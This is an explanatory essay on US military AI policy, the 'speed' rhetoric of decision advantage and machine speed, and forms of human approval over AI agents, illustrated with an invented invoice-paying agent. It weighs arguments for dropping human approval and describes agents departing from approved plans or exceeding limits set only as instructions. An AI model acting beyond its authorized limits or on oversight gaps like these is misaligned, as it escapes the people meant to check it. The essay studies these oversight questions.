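# Military speed language in United States AI policy and human authorization of civilian AI agents

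## The policy documents and the forms of human control

US military planners argue that AI lets a force decide faster than its opponent, and that waiting for a person to approve each step may become the slowest part of the process. Companies and civilian agencies have begun to give ordinary work, such as answering customers, writing software and paying bills, to AI systems that act on their own, and they must also decide when a person has to approve an action first. Whether the military argument has loosened civilian approval practices depends partly on what government policy papers can require and on what "human oversight" lets a person prevent.

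Three White House documents matter most here. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced NSM-25.

### What each document can command

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president. The Conference Board's *Types of Presidential Actions* defines it much like any other presidential memorandum, except that its recipients are departments and agencies that report to the president through the National Security Council. Presidents often change the name of these orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) lists National Security Presidential Directives under George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directives under Obama and National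 Security Presidential Memoranda under Trump. The name makes no legal difference. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concludes that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order and normally remains in force after a change of administration until a president acts again. NSM-25, for example, remained in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term before he rescinded it.

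A national security memorandum binds officials. Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to fifteen of them, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director, and to no company. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI companies, allies and rivals such as China among the likely audiences for Biden's NSM-25, but that memorandum assigned its tasks to agencies. The CSIS paper interprets the verb "coordinate", in the passage on data centres and power lines, as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority in that area.

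A memorandum affects companies mostly through their contracts. Trump ordered agency heads to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy in NSPM-11. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's main principles into contract requirements. These measures do not apply to a firm that sells nothing to the government, either directly or through another contractor.

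No one outside government can directly enforce these orders. Section 8(c) of NSM-25 disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States", and Trump's NSPM-11 keeps the same wording. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that courts cannot directly review a president's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies make decisions. People can, however, challenge what an agency does to carry out a president's order, and a court may set that action aside if it conflicts with a statute. If an agency's software wrongly put a traveller on a watchlist, she could argue that the agency broke a law or violated the Constitution, but showing that it skipped a test required by NSM-25 would not be enough to win.

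Congress can withhold money or change the underlying statute, although the Congressional Research Service cautions that Congress may lack the power to repeal a directive that rests on the president's own constitutional authority. Congress also needs information to use its powers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, pointed out in Just Security that Biden had requested several reports for himself or his national security adviser but none for Congress.

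For ordinary civilian agencies, the more important document is M-25-21, the current memorandum on agencies' use of AI, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB addressed it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, and wrote that agencies "must follow" the requirements in its appendix. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, these include an AI strategy, a Chief AI Officer and risk management for high-impact uses, which are those that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. AGORA's editors class the memorandum as applying mainly to government. OMB, like the president, reaches private firms through purchasing. Another OMB memorandum requires agencies to write its principles into new AI contracts, and it lapses after two years unless the OMB director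 extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

The AI Action Plan is a list of policies that the administration recommends to its own agencies. According to Richards, a presidential paper has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president. Even with such a power behind it, a recommendation does not order anybody to do anything. It becomes binding only when officials turn it into an order, an OMB memorandum, a regulation or a contract term. Officials can still see from the plan what the White House wants, which is presumably why administrations publish such plans.

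A department strategy has the narrowest reach because the head of one department uses it to set priorities for that department's own staff. The Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, can order commanders and purchasing offices to follow his strategy, but not the Department of Agriculture or a private bookkeeping firm. The department usually puts detailed rules in directives instead. The best known in this field is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems.

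### National security systems, civilian government and private products

Which policy document applies depends more on the AI system than on the agency that runs it. A national security system is a government information system used for military, intelligence or related purposes. Biden applied NSM-25's requirements to the intelligence agencies and to any other agency "when they use AI as a component of a National Security System". OMB's M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of such a system, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. A civilian department could therefore fall under NSM-25 for a classified intelligence tool and under OMB's rules for a chatbot that answers taxpayers.

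Neither set of rules governs AI products sold by private companies to private customers. A company that sells an AI assistant to dentists, for example, is accountable to its customers and insurers and is subject to general law.

Inside government, the line between national security and domestic uses of AI is not always clear. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Just Security that the two have always overlapped in some places, such as the border. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complained in the same collection that the public did not know which programs would fall under NSM-25 and which under OMB's memorandum. Biden also asked for a national security framework as consistent as possible with OMB's policies, and Trump, in NSPM-11, asked for consistency with OMB's requirements "to the extent appropriate".

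There is still good reason to consider military and civilian settings separately. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) examines the systems grouped together as "military AI", from targeting aids and autonomous weapons to logistics and office paperwork, and argues that a criticism of one type will not always apply to another. Arguments in favour should be treated with the same caution. A good case for letting a missile defence system fire without waiting for human approval does not by itself justify letting software pay suppliers without that approval, even when the supplier is delivering to an army base.

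### One agent under five kinds of control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools or other software. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, but an agent with access to the mail server can also send it. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026), on May 7, 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partners issued the first federal guidance document aimed specifically at the cybersecurity risks of autonomous agents.

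Take a wholesaler that receives 400 invoices a month. Its agent opens each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, updates the supplier's record and sends the payment through the company's bank. One invoice this month is a fraud, a bill for $48,000 in the name of a real supplier but with a thief's bank account on it. (The company and its figures are invented.)

Under the strictest arrangement, the agent prepares each payment and waits until a clerk approves it. This is a clear case of a human in the loop, a term that *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) uses for operators who must authorize the release of force. The clerk can block any single payment, including the $48,000 one, provided she checks the account number. Checking takes twenty hours a month at three minutes an invoice. At twenty seconds an invoice, it takes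 a little over two hours, but she will read little besides the total.

The effectiveness of human approval also depends on which actions require it. If a company requires approval only for payments, its agent may already have copied a thief's account number from an invoice into a supplier's record. The person reviewing the payment will then see that the invoice and the record match.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It gets worse under pressure and stress, which is why Bode worries about it in war. The Biden administration's NSM-25 lists it among the risks of poor training. It also affects accounts departments, where a clerk who has seen 300 correct invoices has every reason to expect the next one to be correct. Bode warns more generally that a person in the loop can give the appearance of control without having much effect on the decision.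 Prior approval gives the clerk the power to prevent a bad payment, but whether she uses it depends on her time, her information and whether her boss minds delays.

Approving a plan takes less of a manager's time than approving each payment. Each Friday the agent lists the payments it proposes to make, and the manager approves the list once before the agent pays anything. She can strike out a supplier or hold back a large payment until cash comes in, and she may notice something that a clerk checking one invoice at a time would miss, such as the same delivery billed twice. She cannot prevent problems that arise while the agent carries out the plan. Suppose the bank rejects a transfer, and the agent finds a newer account number in an email and sends the money there. The manager approved paying that supplier, but she never saw the new account number. The company can require the agent to come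 back to her whenever it departs from the plan, but then it would interrupt her more often.

Under pre-authorization, a person approves a defined class of actions in advance, within stated limits. The wholesaler might let the agent pay any invoice under $5,000 from a supplier on an approved list, up to $60,000 a day, and send everything else to the clerk. The $48,000 fraud now exceeds the limit and goes to the clerk, who has far fewer genuine invoices to review than before and so may actually look at it. A thief who knows the limit can instead send ten invoices of $4,800, which total the same $48,000, stay under the daily ceiling, and are paid before any person sees them. People can prevent only the kinds of payment they thought of when they wrote the rule. If the limits exist only as an instruction to the agent, a mistaken or manipulated agent can break them. The agent's mistake matters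 much less if the bank refuses any transfer above $5,000 without a second signature.

The company could instead let the agent pay invoices as it goes while the clerk watches a screen with a button that freezes the account. She is now "on the loop", meaning that the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. In Bode's military version, the operator may have only a time-limited veto over a system that can detect targets and fire on them by itself. How much control the person has depends on how much time they have to step in. If the bank holds each transfer for an hour, the clerk has an hour to catch the fraud. If transfers are instant and the agent pays the month's invoices in two minutes, she can stop the payments still in the queue, but the $48,000 may be gone before she has read the supplier's name.

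Review afterwards comes too late to stop the payment, but it may prevent the next loss. An auditor goes through the month's records, finds the fraud, asks the bank to recover the money and has the company change the agent's instructions. How well this works depends on whether the first loss is reversible, as a bank transfer sometimes is, and on whether the agent left a usable audit trail. For federal agencies, the trail is partly a legal matter. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers how records law applies to an AI system's inputs, outputs and audit trails.

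Real companies mix these arrangements, with standing limits for small bills, a signature for large ones and an audit at the end of the year. Switching between them can be a bigger change than it looks. Human authorization is a person's approval that must come before a system may act. It remains in a weaker form when the wholesaler replaces the clerk's approvals with standing limits, because somebody still decided in advance what the agent may do. It disappears if the company gives the agent free use of the account and relies on the clerk watching a screen or on the auditor. Policy terms can obscure this difference. In NSPM-11, the White House defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The clerk with the freeze button would meet that definition, and arguably so would the auditor, though neither approved anything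 beforehand.

How far did the military language of speed enter national AI policy, and did it change what anyone expects of the people who oversee civilian agents, such as the clerk with her 400 invoices? Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a turn to "speed of adoption first", which concerns how quickly the government buys and fields AI. A government can buy an agent quickly and still require a person's signature before it acts.

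## What decision advantage and machine speed mean in defence documents

Decision advantage is the ability to make better or earlier decisions than an opponent. Machine speed means acting or responding too fast for a person to follow and approve each step. Defence officials often use both ideas in the same speech, but they affect the person in charge very differently. A general who finds the enemy's tanks an hour before the enemy finds hers has a decision advantage, and she can spend half of that hour deciding what to do. A system that shoots down rockets seconds after detecting them works at machine speed, and nobody has time to approve each shot.

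The word "speed" adds to the confusion, because it can refer to sensing, deciding or acting as well as to buying.

### Boyd's OODA loop

Much of this vocabulary goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, published on Slightly East of New, a website devoted to his ideas, dates his use of the term "OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest, although he did not sketch the loop until the early 1990s.

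A pilot in a dogfight sees her opponent turn, recognises the manoeuvre, chooses a response and flies it. If she changes course again before he has worked out what she is doing, his next move will be based on an outdated view of the situation. *Boyd's Big Ideas* (Slightly East of New, 2010) reproduces a slide on which Boyd advised fighters to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better yet, to get inside their loop. He wanted events to keep diverging from the enemy's understanding of them until the enemy became confused.

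That picture is roughly what Boyd meant by orientation. He defined it as the "images, views, or impressions of the world" that a person forms from heredity, culture, past experience and present circumstances. Two officers can look at the same radar track, and one will see an attack while the other, who has fallen for a feint before, waits. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, stresses that Boyd's full loop was more than a simple circle. Orientation affects what people notice as well as what they decide, and the results of their actions feed back into it.

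Raw speed matters less in this version of the loop than in the popular one. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical contest in which side B goes through the loop faster, but only side A can monitor how the other side understands the situation. A controls the pace of events and so holds the initiative, at least until B gets a chance to recover. *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (Price, 2024) quotes Frans Osinga, who has long studied Boyd's work and considers it a misconception that the loop is mainly about cycling faster than the opponent.

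Boyd also doubted that equipment would fix problems of command. After the chaotic evacuation of Saigon in 1975 and the failed rescue of American hostages from Iran in 1980, he complained that the institutional response was to add sensors, computers and satellites. He proposed instead "a way that emphasizes the implicit nature of human beings". Price thinks Boyd overcorrected, since few Americans would now want to go to war without airborne radar. Even so, Boyd's doubts fit poorly with a Pentagon command system whose planners took his loop as their foundation, because that system depends on sensors and AI.

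### Decision advantage, from intelligence to doctrine

The term "decision advantage" has a separate history in the study of intelligence. Jennifer Sims developed a theory of it in her book *Decision Advantage* (2022). Rocky Mountain Navy's *Creating decision advantage with Jennifer Sims in Decision Advantage* (2025) quotes her definition, which involves "having more options than an opponent has" and being able to choose among them with greater certainty, better timing and more impact. Timing is only one part of this definition. Svendsen's (2023) review notes that the book's cases run from the Spanish Armada to cyberwar, so the advantage does not depend on computers.

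The term is older than Sims's book. Price quotes John MacGaffin and Peter Oleson, who made two points in 2015, neither about speed: good intelligence leaves a decision-maker "better informed", and this matters most when the opponent lacks the same insight.

The armed services added speed, though to different degrees. The Air Force's definition of November 2021 begins with "situational understanding" and also covers exchanging information and making and communicating decisions, but it has no word that means fast. In the same year, the head of Army Futures Command explained a related Army phrase, "decision dominance", as a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary", which covers everything except buying. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) says that military thinkers have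 long associated advantage with going through the OODA loop "more skillfully and rapidly than an adversary".

Joint Publication 3-0 (2022), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for campaigns and operations, asks leaders to decide "at the speed required to outpace adversaries". It lists three means: automation, preplanned responses and mission command, under which a senior officer states an aim and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. Only automation necessarily involves a machine. Preplanned responses resemble the standing limits that the wholesaler gave its agent for small invoices, because a person decides in advance. Mission command saves time by letting someone closer to the fight decide.

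A commander with decision advantage may have longer to think. In 2021, US Northern Command, which defends North America, was developing AI tools that gather data and suggest ways to intercept a threat. Its officials praised the AI for quickly providing the best options, a job that "a slow human" had done in the past. One of the project's leaders said that "the human now can have more time and more options" to make the decision. The software took over the work of assembling options, and a commander still made the choice.

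This works only while the commander can absorb what the software produces. Price describes what Jeffrey Reilly, another officer-educator, calls the "OODA point", where data become too fast and complex for people to handle and operators must rely increasingly on AI. Past that point, decision advantage starts to depend on machine speed.

### Robert Work and machine speed

Officials have mostly used "machine speed" without defining it. An early and fairly clear example is *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015), a speech given in December 2015. It presented the Third Offset, a plan to restore an American lead that Russia and China were eroding. The first offset had relied on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s, the second had relied on precision-guided weapons from the 1970s, and the third would rely on AI and autonomy.

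Work told his audience that "when you're under attack, especially at machine speeds, we want to have a machine" for protection, referring to the attacker's speed. He gave the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which works out where incoming missiles will land and does not fire at those heading for empty ground. He also argued that a person working at human speed cannot fight off a determined cyberattack.

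His third example came from electronic warfare. When an American aircraft detected an unfamiliar signal, the pilot used to fly home so specialists could study it, and a countermeasure might follow some time later. Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to let machines work out a response during the mission. In this case the machine takes over the analysis that people used to do on the ground, as well as reacting quickly.

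In the sentence just before his remark about machine speeds, Work said that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". He reconciled the two statements by deliberately limiting machine speed to defence against attacks that are too fast for people to respond to. This limit is harder to maintain than it sounds, since an air defence system can also hit a crewed aircraft.

Much of the speech was about decision advantage, although Work did not call it that. He described the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which combines information from all around the aircraft, as "allowing humans to make better decisions faster". He recalled a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. He predicted that authoritarian governments would distrust their own people and drift towards full automation, while America's advantage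 would lie in its personnel. He said in a later speech, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, that the aim was to accelerate human control of forces without replacing it, and that the new technology would permanently "change the human OODA loop".

Work also said the Pentagon was working on acquisition reform because it had "to reduce cycle times". He thus wanted all four kinds of speed, but his argument that machines need to act without waiting for a person concerned particular kinds of attack.

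### The strategies of 2018 to 2023

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy focused much more on adoption. The Department of Defense announced it in February 2019 in *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In the public summary, the department pledged to "accelerate the adoption of AI" and to improve the "affordability, effectiveness, and speed of our operations". The first phrase concerns buying and fielding. The second is broad, but the department's examples are mostly modest, such as predicting when a part will fail and taking over repetitive data work. The closest the strategy came to Sims's idea was a passage on using AI to help commanders explore new options and choose among them.

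The department promised to "empower, not replace, those who serve". It expected AI to free staff for higher-level reasoning and judgment, and called the human role there "critical". It also warned that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into complicated work. A commander could honour these statements of purpose without approving each action a system takes.

Machine speed was much more central to the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had created and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. The report warned against going without AI when opponents operate "at machine speeds". The commissioners doubted that people could keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks without help from machines. Like Work in his speech, they worried about how fast an attacker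 could act. They also considered autonomous weapons compatible with the laws of war if a human commander or operator had authorized their use and other conditions were met, and they wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

In March 2022 the Pentagon addressed sensing and deciding in its strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) lists the ability to "regain and maintain information and decision advantage" among the department's top priorities. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the aim as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", in a statement quoted in C4ISRNET's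 *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022). Breaking Defense quotes the strategy on using automation and AI to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle", which is almost Boyd's wording.

The planners divided the task into three functions: "sense, make sense, and act". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy* explains that AI would do much of its work in the "make sense" function, by processing sensor data for commanders. The "act" function depends on communications, and on training so that "lower-level commanders can make decisions when needed". A commander who no longer has to ask headquarters can act sooner, and a person still makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* likewise presents the system as a way for commanders to make better decisions.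 The planners seem to have assumed, rather than required, that a human commander would make the decision.

The Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, published in November 2023, linked the two kinds of speed by making "decision advantage" the goal and faster adoption the means of achieving it. The department hoped for better awareness of the battlefield, more adaptable planning, more dependable supply, more efficient office work and faster "kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so only that last item clearly concerns how quickly a force acts. The strategy put responsible AI at the top of a pyramid that rests on good data, but the department's specific requirement for human judgment over weapons is in the separate directive on autonomy. The 2023 strategy still has some standing, since the Department of the Air Force's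 *DAF AI Strategy* cites both it and its 2026 successor as authorities.

Officials still treat adoption and advantage as nearly the same thing. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes its head as "accelerating adoption across every echelon to deliver decision advantage to the warfighter". The Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, from April 2026, promises "decisive decision advantage" and military dominance "from the boardroom to the battlefield", which extends the language of dominance to a setting with no obvious opponent.

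### The January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued the current strategy on January 9, 2026, as one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and followed it with a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force and describes military AI as a race. Hegseth divided the work into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise (office and administrative work), and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to lead it. The last column below classifies each project by the main kind of speed it seeks.

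| Area | Project | Purpose | What would get faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI | Developing tactics |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | Deciding, and possibly acting |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation, with feedback between simulation, development and operations | Developing and testing |
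| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Developing weapons |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Moving deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure" | Unclear |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Leading commercial AI models for three million civilian and military staff | Adoption |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying AI agents that do office work | Adoption, then office work |

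Each project has a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to choose at least three projects to follow these.

Agent Network comes closest to machine speed. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* calls the project's products "battle management agents". Battle management means keeping track of a fight and assigning forces and weapons to threats. An agent that drafts a campaign plan for a general's staff may give them decision advantage. An agent that carries out steps in a kill chain may act before anyone on that staff can follow what it is doing. Hegseth put both uses under one project and did not specify which steps need a person's approval.

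Most of Hegseth's deadlines concern buying and fielding. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he asked the Department of War to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. An office that refuses a data request from the department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also ordered "operational cycle-time metrics" for the seven projects without explaining which cycle they measure. Requiring a commander's approval would lengthen the time from detecting a target to striking it, but would not affect the time between software updates.

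Hegseth added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, but in a government office it can also mean getting departments to agree. He did not say which he meant, and the sentence is much more alarming in the first sense.

The strategy's best-known slogan, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in the Department of War's press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. He added that the department would match the "velocity of America's AI industry" and bring the best frontier models into its workforce. A company's velocity is how fast it builds and releases products, so Michael was talking mainly about adopting AI quickly. Courtney (2026), in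 *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for Pentagon programme managers, likewise interprets Hegseth's memorandum as a mandate for "wartime speeds of AI adoption".

The Department of War press release also claims "decision superiority", but its argument is about the quality of the software's answers and has little to do with speed. After promising to remove "woke DEI" from military AI, the department stated that "objective, mission-first systems" would "guarantee decision superiority". The shorter Department of War summary instead says that the department must match the private sector's speed to keep decision superiority on the battlefield. Neither text explains how quick adoption would produce better decisions. Hegseth's memorandum contains neither "decision superiority" nor "decision advantage", and it never mentions machine speed.

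Hegseth did not ask for human judgment in the memorandum. The word "human" appears only in "human flourishing", part of a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders. He used a passage on "Responsible AI" to reject models with ideological "tuning" and to require contract terms that allow "any lawful use". Leaving out human judgment did not repeal the directive on autonomous weapons or any other rule. But Hegseth told the Department of War's AI chief to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements unless they come from a statute. He listed data sharing, security authorizations, testing, contracting and hiring among the things that slow the department down. He did not list human approval, although the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

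## The argument that speed requires removing human approval

Some defence writers have argued openly that human approval takes too long. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tempo, the pace at which each side decides and acts, settles the contest.
2. The side with the faster decision cycle wins.
3. Human approval is the slowest step in that cycle.
4. The opponent will drop human approval.
5. Therefore we must drop it too.

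Few people defend all five lines without qualification. The two strongest published versions of the argument are more carefully stated than the list, and they rely on different lines.

### Two published versions

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, is the clearest statement of the case. The essayist argues that AI can shrink the first two steps of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) almost to nothing but cannot speed up a person's thinking, so "the cycle runs at human speed" as long as a person has to decide. An opponent who lets a machine carry out all four steps would, the essayist argues, be faster by orders of magnitude. The essayist wants people to go on deciding in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel work, and limits the argument to cases where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, with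 cyber defence as the main example. The essayist is much more hesitant about lethal force and opposes a rush to full autonomy there.

The essayist also argues that a reviewer who repeats all of the AI's work cancels most of the benefit of using it, while one who repeats none of it adds little. Reviewers who cannot keep up start to approve whatever reaches them, so the force accepts the delay without becoming any safer. One of the essayist's best examples, which does not involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. To satisfy Pentagon restrictions, Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes, but the escorts often did not understand what they were entering.

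Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, had reached a similar conclusion by the end of 2024, though they barely mention the opponent's rules. They compare future commanders to Lucy and Ethel in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up and resort to hiding them in their mouths and hats. Sensors and drones will present a commander with decisions faster than she can make them, and each late decision makes the next one more out of date. Hill and Gerras expect her to improvise while formally remaining in the loop. She may approve recommendations in bundles, as the wholesaler's manager does on Fridays, accept them without the required checks, or change the system's settings without permission so that it handles more cases by itself.

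The evidence for this is mostly psychological theory and a few quotations from Israeli officers. The mechanism is still plausible, and it could occur even without an enemy, because it requires only that one person face more decisions than they can handle.

### Whether the faster side wins

Speed decides some contests, such as whether a tank's defences react before a rocket arrives. Wars and campaigns are different, and Johnson argues that a force can go through the loop quickly and still misunderstand what is happening. Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, and he doubts that they can determine when a commander should sue for peace or whether restraint will work better than coercion. He also quotes a less familiar passage in which Boyd wrote that higher levels of command have longer cycles, and that a force loses its cohesion unless the fast rhythm of its small units fits within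 the slower rhythm above them. For example, a drone unit that acts faster than its headquarters might win every engagement in a battle that its government was about to call off.

Speed is also less valuable when the system is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gave an example in an April 2026 paper calling for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The image recognition in Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies objects in drone footage, was trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When analysts tried to use it to track refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, it was not much use until it was trained on Ukrainian images. People noticed the problem that time, but the group fears that a targeting system in unfamiliar conditions would give confident wrong answers without warning, and that an enemy would try to cause such errors. Researchers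 have made image-recognition software misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on the sign.

Acting first isn't always an advantage either. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook light reflecting off clouds for an incoming missile, and the officer Stanislav Petrov overrode it. Johnson cites the case to show why officers down the chain of command need to be able to push back. He also points out that AI has very little real data on nuclear crises to learn from, so its developers would have to rely on simulations. Delay may even be useful in such a crisis, because it gives each side time to find out what the other meant. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay by the undergraduate Anisha Mohammed in Oxford Political Review, suggests building in delays for particularly high-risk decisions for much the same reason.

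### Whether approval is the slowest step

The Air Force has timed part of the cycle in DASH, a series of experiments that test AI on the work of battle management staff. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, people in the third experiment took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the people did. The slow step in these results was planning, and the published figures do not cover how long a commander took to approve a plan.

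They still help the argument a little. Suppose that approval takes one minute. When the staff needed 19 minutes to plan, approval took up a twentieth of the total time. When software plans in one minute, approval takes up half. The commander is no slower than before, but her approval is now the obvious place to look for time to save.

The volume of machine output can make a commander seem slower than she is. In the second experiment, the Department of War reported, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A commander couldn't read a solution every 0.6 seconds, but she would need to make only one decision per problem, which leaves about three minutes for each. She would have good reason to use that time, since in one case only 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, though an adjustment would have raised the figure above 90%.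 The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an Air Force general who still wanted a human to decide that "this is the right thing to do".

It also matters whether each decision is slow or whether decisions are piling up. An officer who needs five minutes per decision can make twelve an hour. If sixty arrive every hour, five officers can keep up, but adding more won't make any single decision faster. Hill and Gerras consider asking for help, and reply that in the worst moments everyone will need it. That is a reasonable objection for a headquarters under attack, but a weak justification for a permanent backlog.

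### Whether the opponent will drop approval

The Cipher Brief essayist asserts that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, and writes that they "may not accept the same ceiling". The essayist names no country that has given up human approval and does not say what adversaries' officers must approve.

Johnson cites writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, who expected AI to automate the OODA loop for autonomous weapons, and machines to replace human observation, judgment and action more generally. They also stressed training and human-machine teamwork. A newspaper forecast is weak evidence of what Chinese units are allowed to do. Johnson sees the same excessive faith in speed in the Pentagon's JADC2 report, which a Chinese officer could quote as evidence that the Americans are about to drop human approval. If each side treats the other's slogans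 as evidence of its plans, both may remove a safeguard that neither wanted to lose. Johnson notes that several scholars expect such spirals, driven by the belief that whoever moves first will gain.

Even good evidence that an opponent had stopped requiring human approval would not show that the United States should do the same. The opponent may gain little from the change if its machines shoot down its own aircraft. A force can also save time through preplanned responses or mission command while people still make the decisions. Whether a particular approval is worth keeping depends on how much harm it prevents and how much is lost by waiting.

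### What an approval is worth

A simple formula makes the comparison easier. Approval pays when

p × d × L > c × t

where p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error, c is the cost of each second of delay and t is the review time in seconds. The left side is the loss that the reviewer can expect to prevent, and the right side is what the delay costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a fuller test of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Theirs also counts false alarms, which here would be good actions that the reviewer wrongly stops.

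In an invented example, an AI system at an army depot reroutes supply trucks, and an officer must approve each change, which takes her 60 seconds. One change in fifty is wrong, and each error costs $10,000. The officer catches half of the errors, so her review saves an average of $100 per change (0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000). On a quiet day, each second of delay costs $1, so the review costs $60 and the army comes out $40 ahead. When the trucks are within range of enemy artillery, each second costs $20, so the review costs $1,200 and still saves only $100. The review saves more than it costs only when a second of delay costs less than about $1.67.

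Shortening t, the obvious remedy, also lowers d. The officer in the table below catches fewer errors as she reviews faster. Her catch rates, like the other figures, are invented.

| Review time | Share of errors caught | Value of approval | Cost at $1 a second | Cost at $20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.5 | $100 | $60 | $1,200 |
| 20 seconds | 0.2 | $40 | $20 | $400 |
| 5 seconds | 0.05 | $10 | $5 | $100 |
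| 2 seconds | 0 | $0 | $2 | $40 |

When delay costs $20 a second, none of these reviews is worth the money. A five-second review would break even only if the officer still caught half of the errors, and a review longer than ten seconds would lose money even if she caught all of them. At $1 a second, the full minute is the best of the four, and only the two-second glance loses money. Hurrying the officer on a quiet day therefore loses most of the value of her review.

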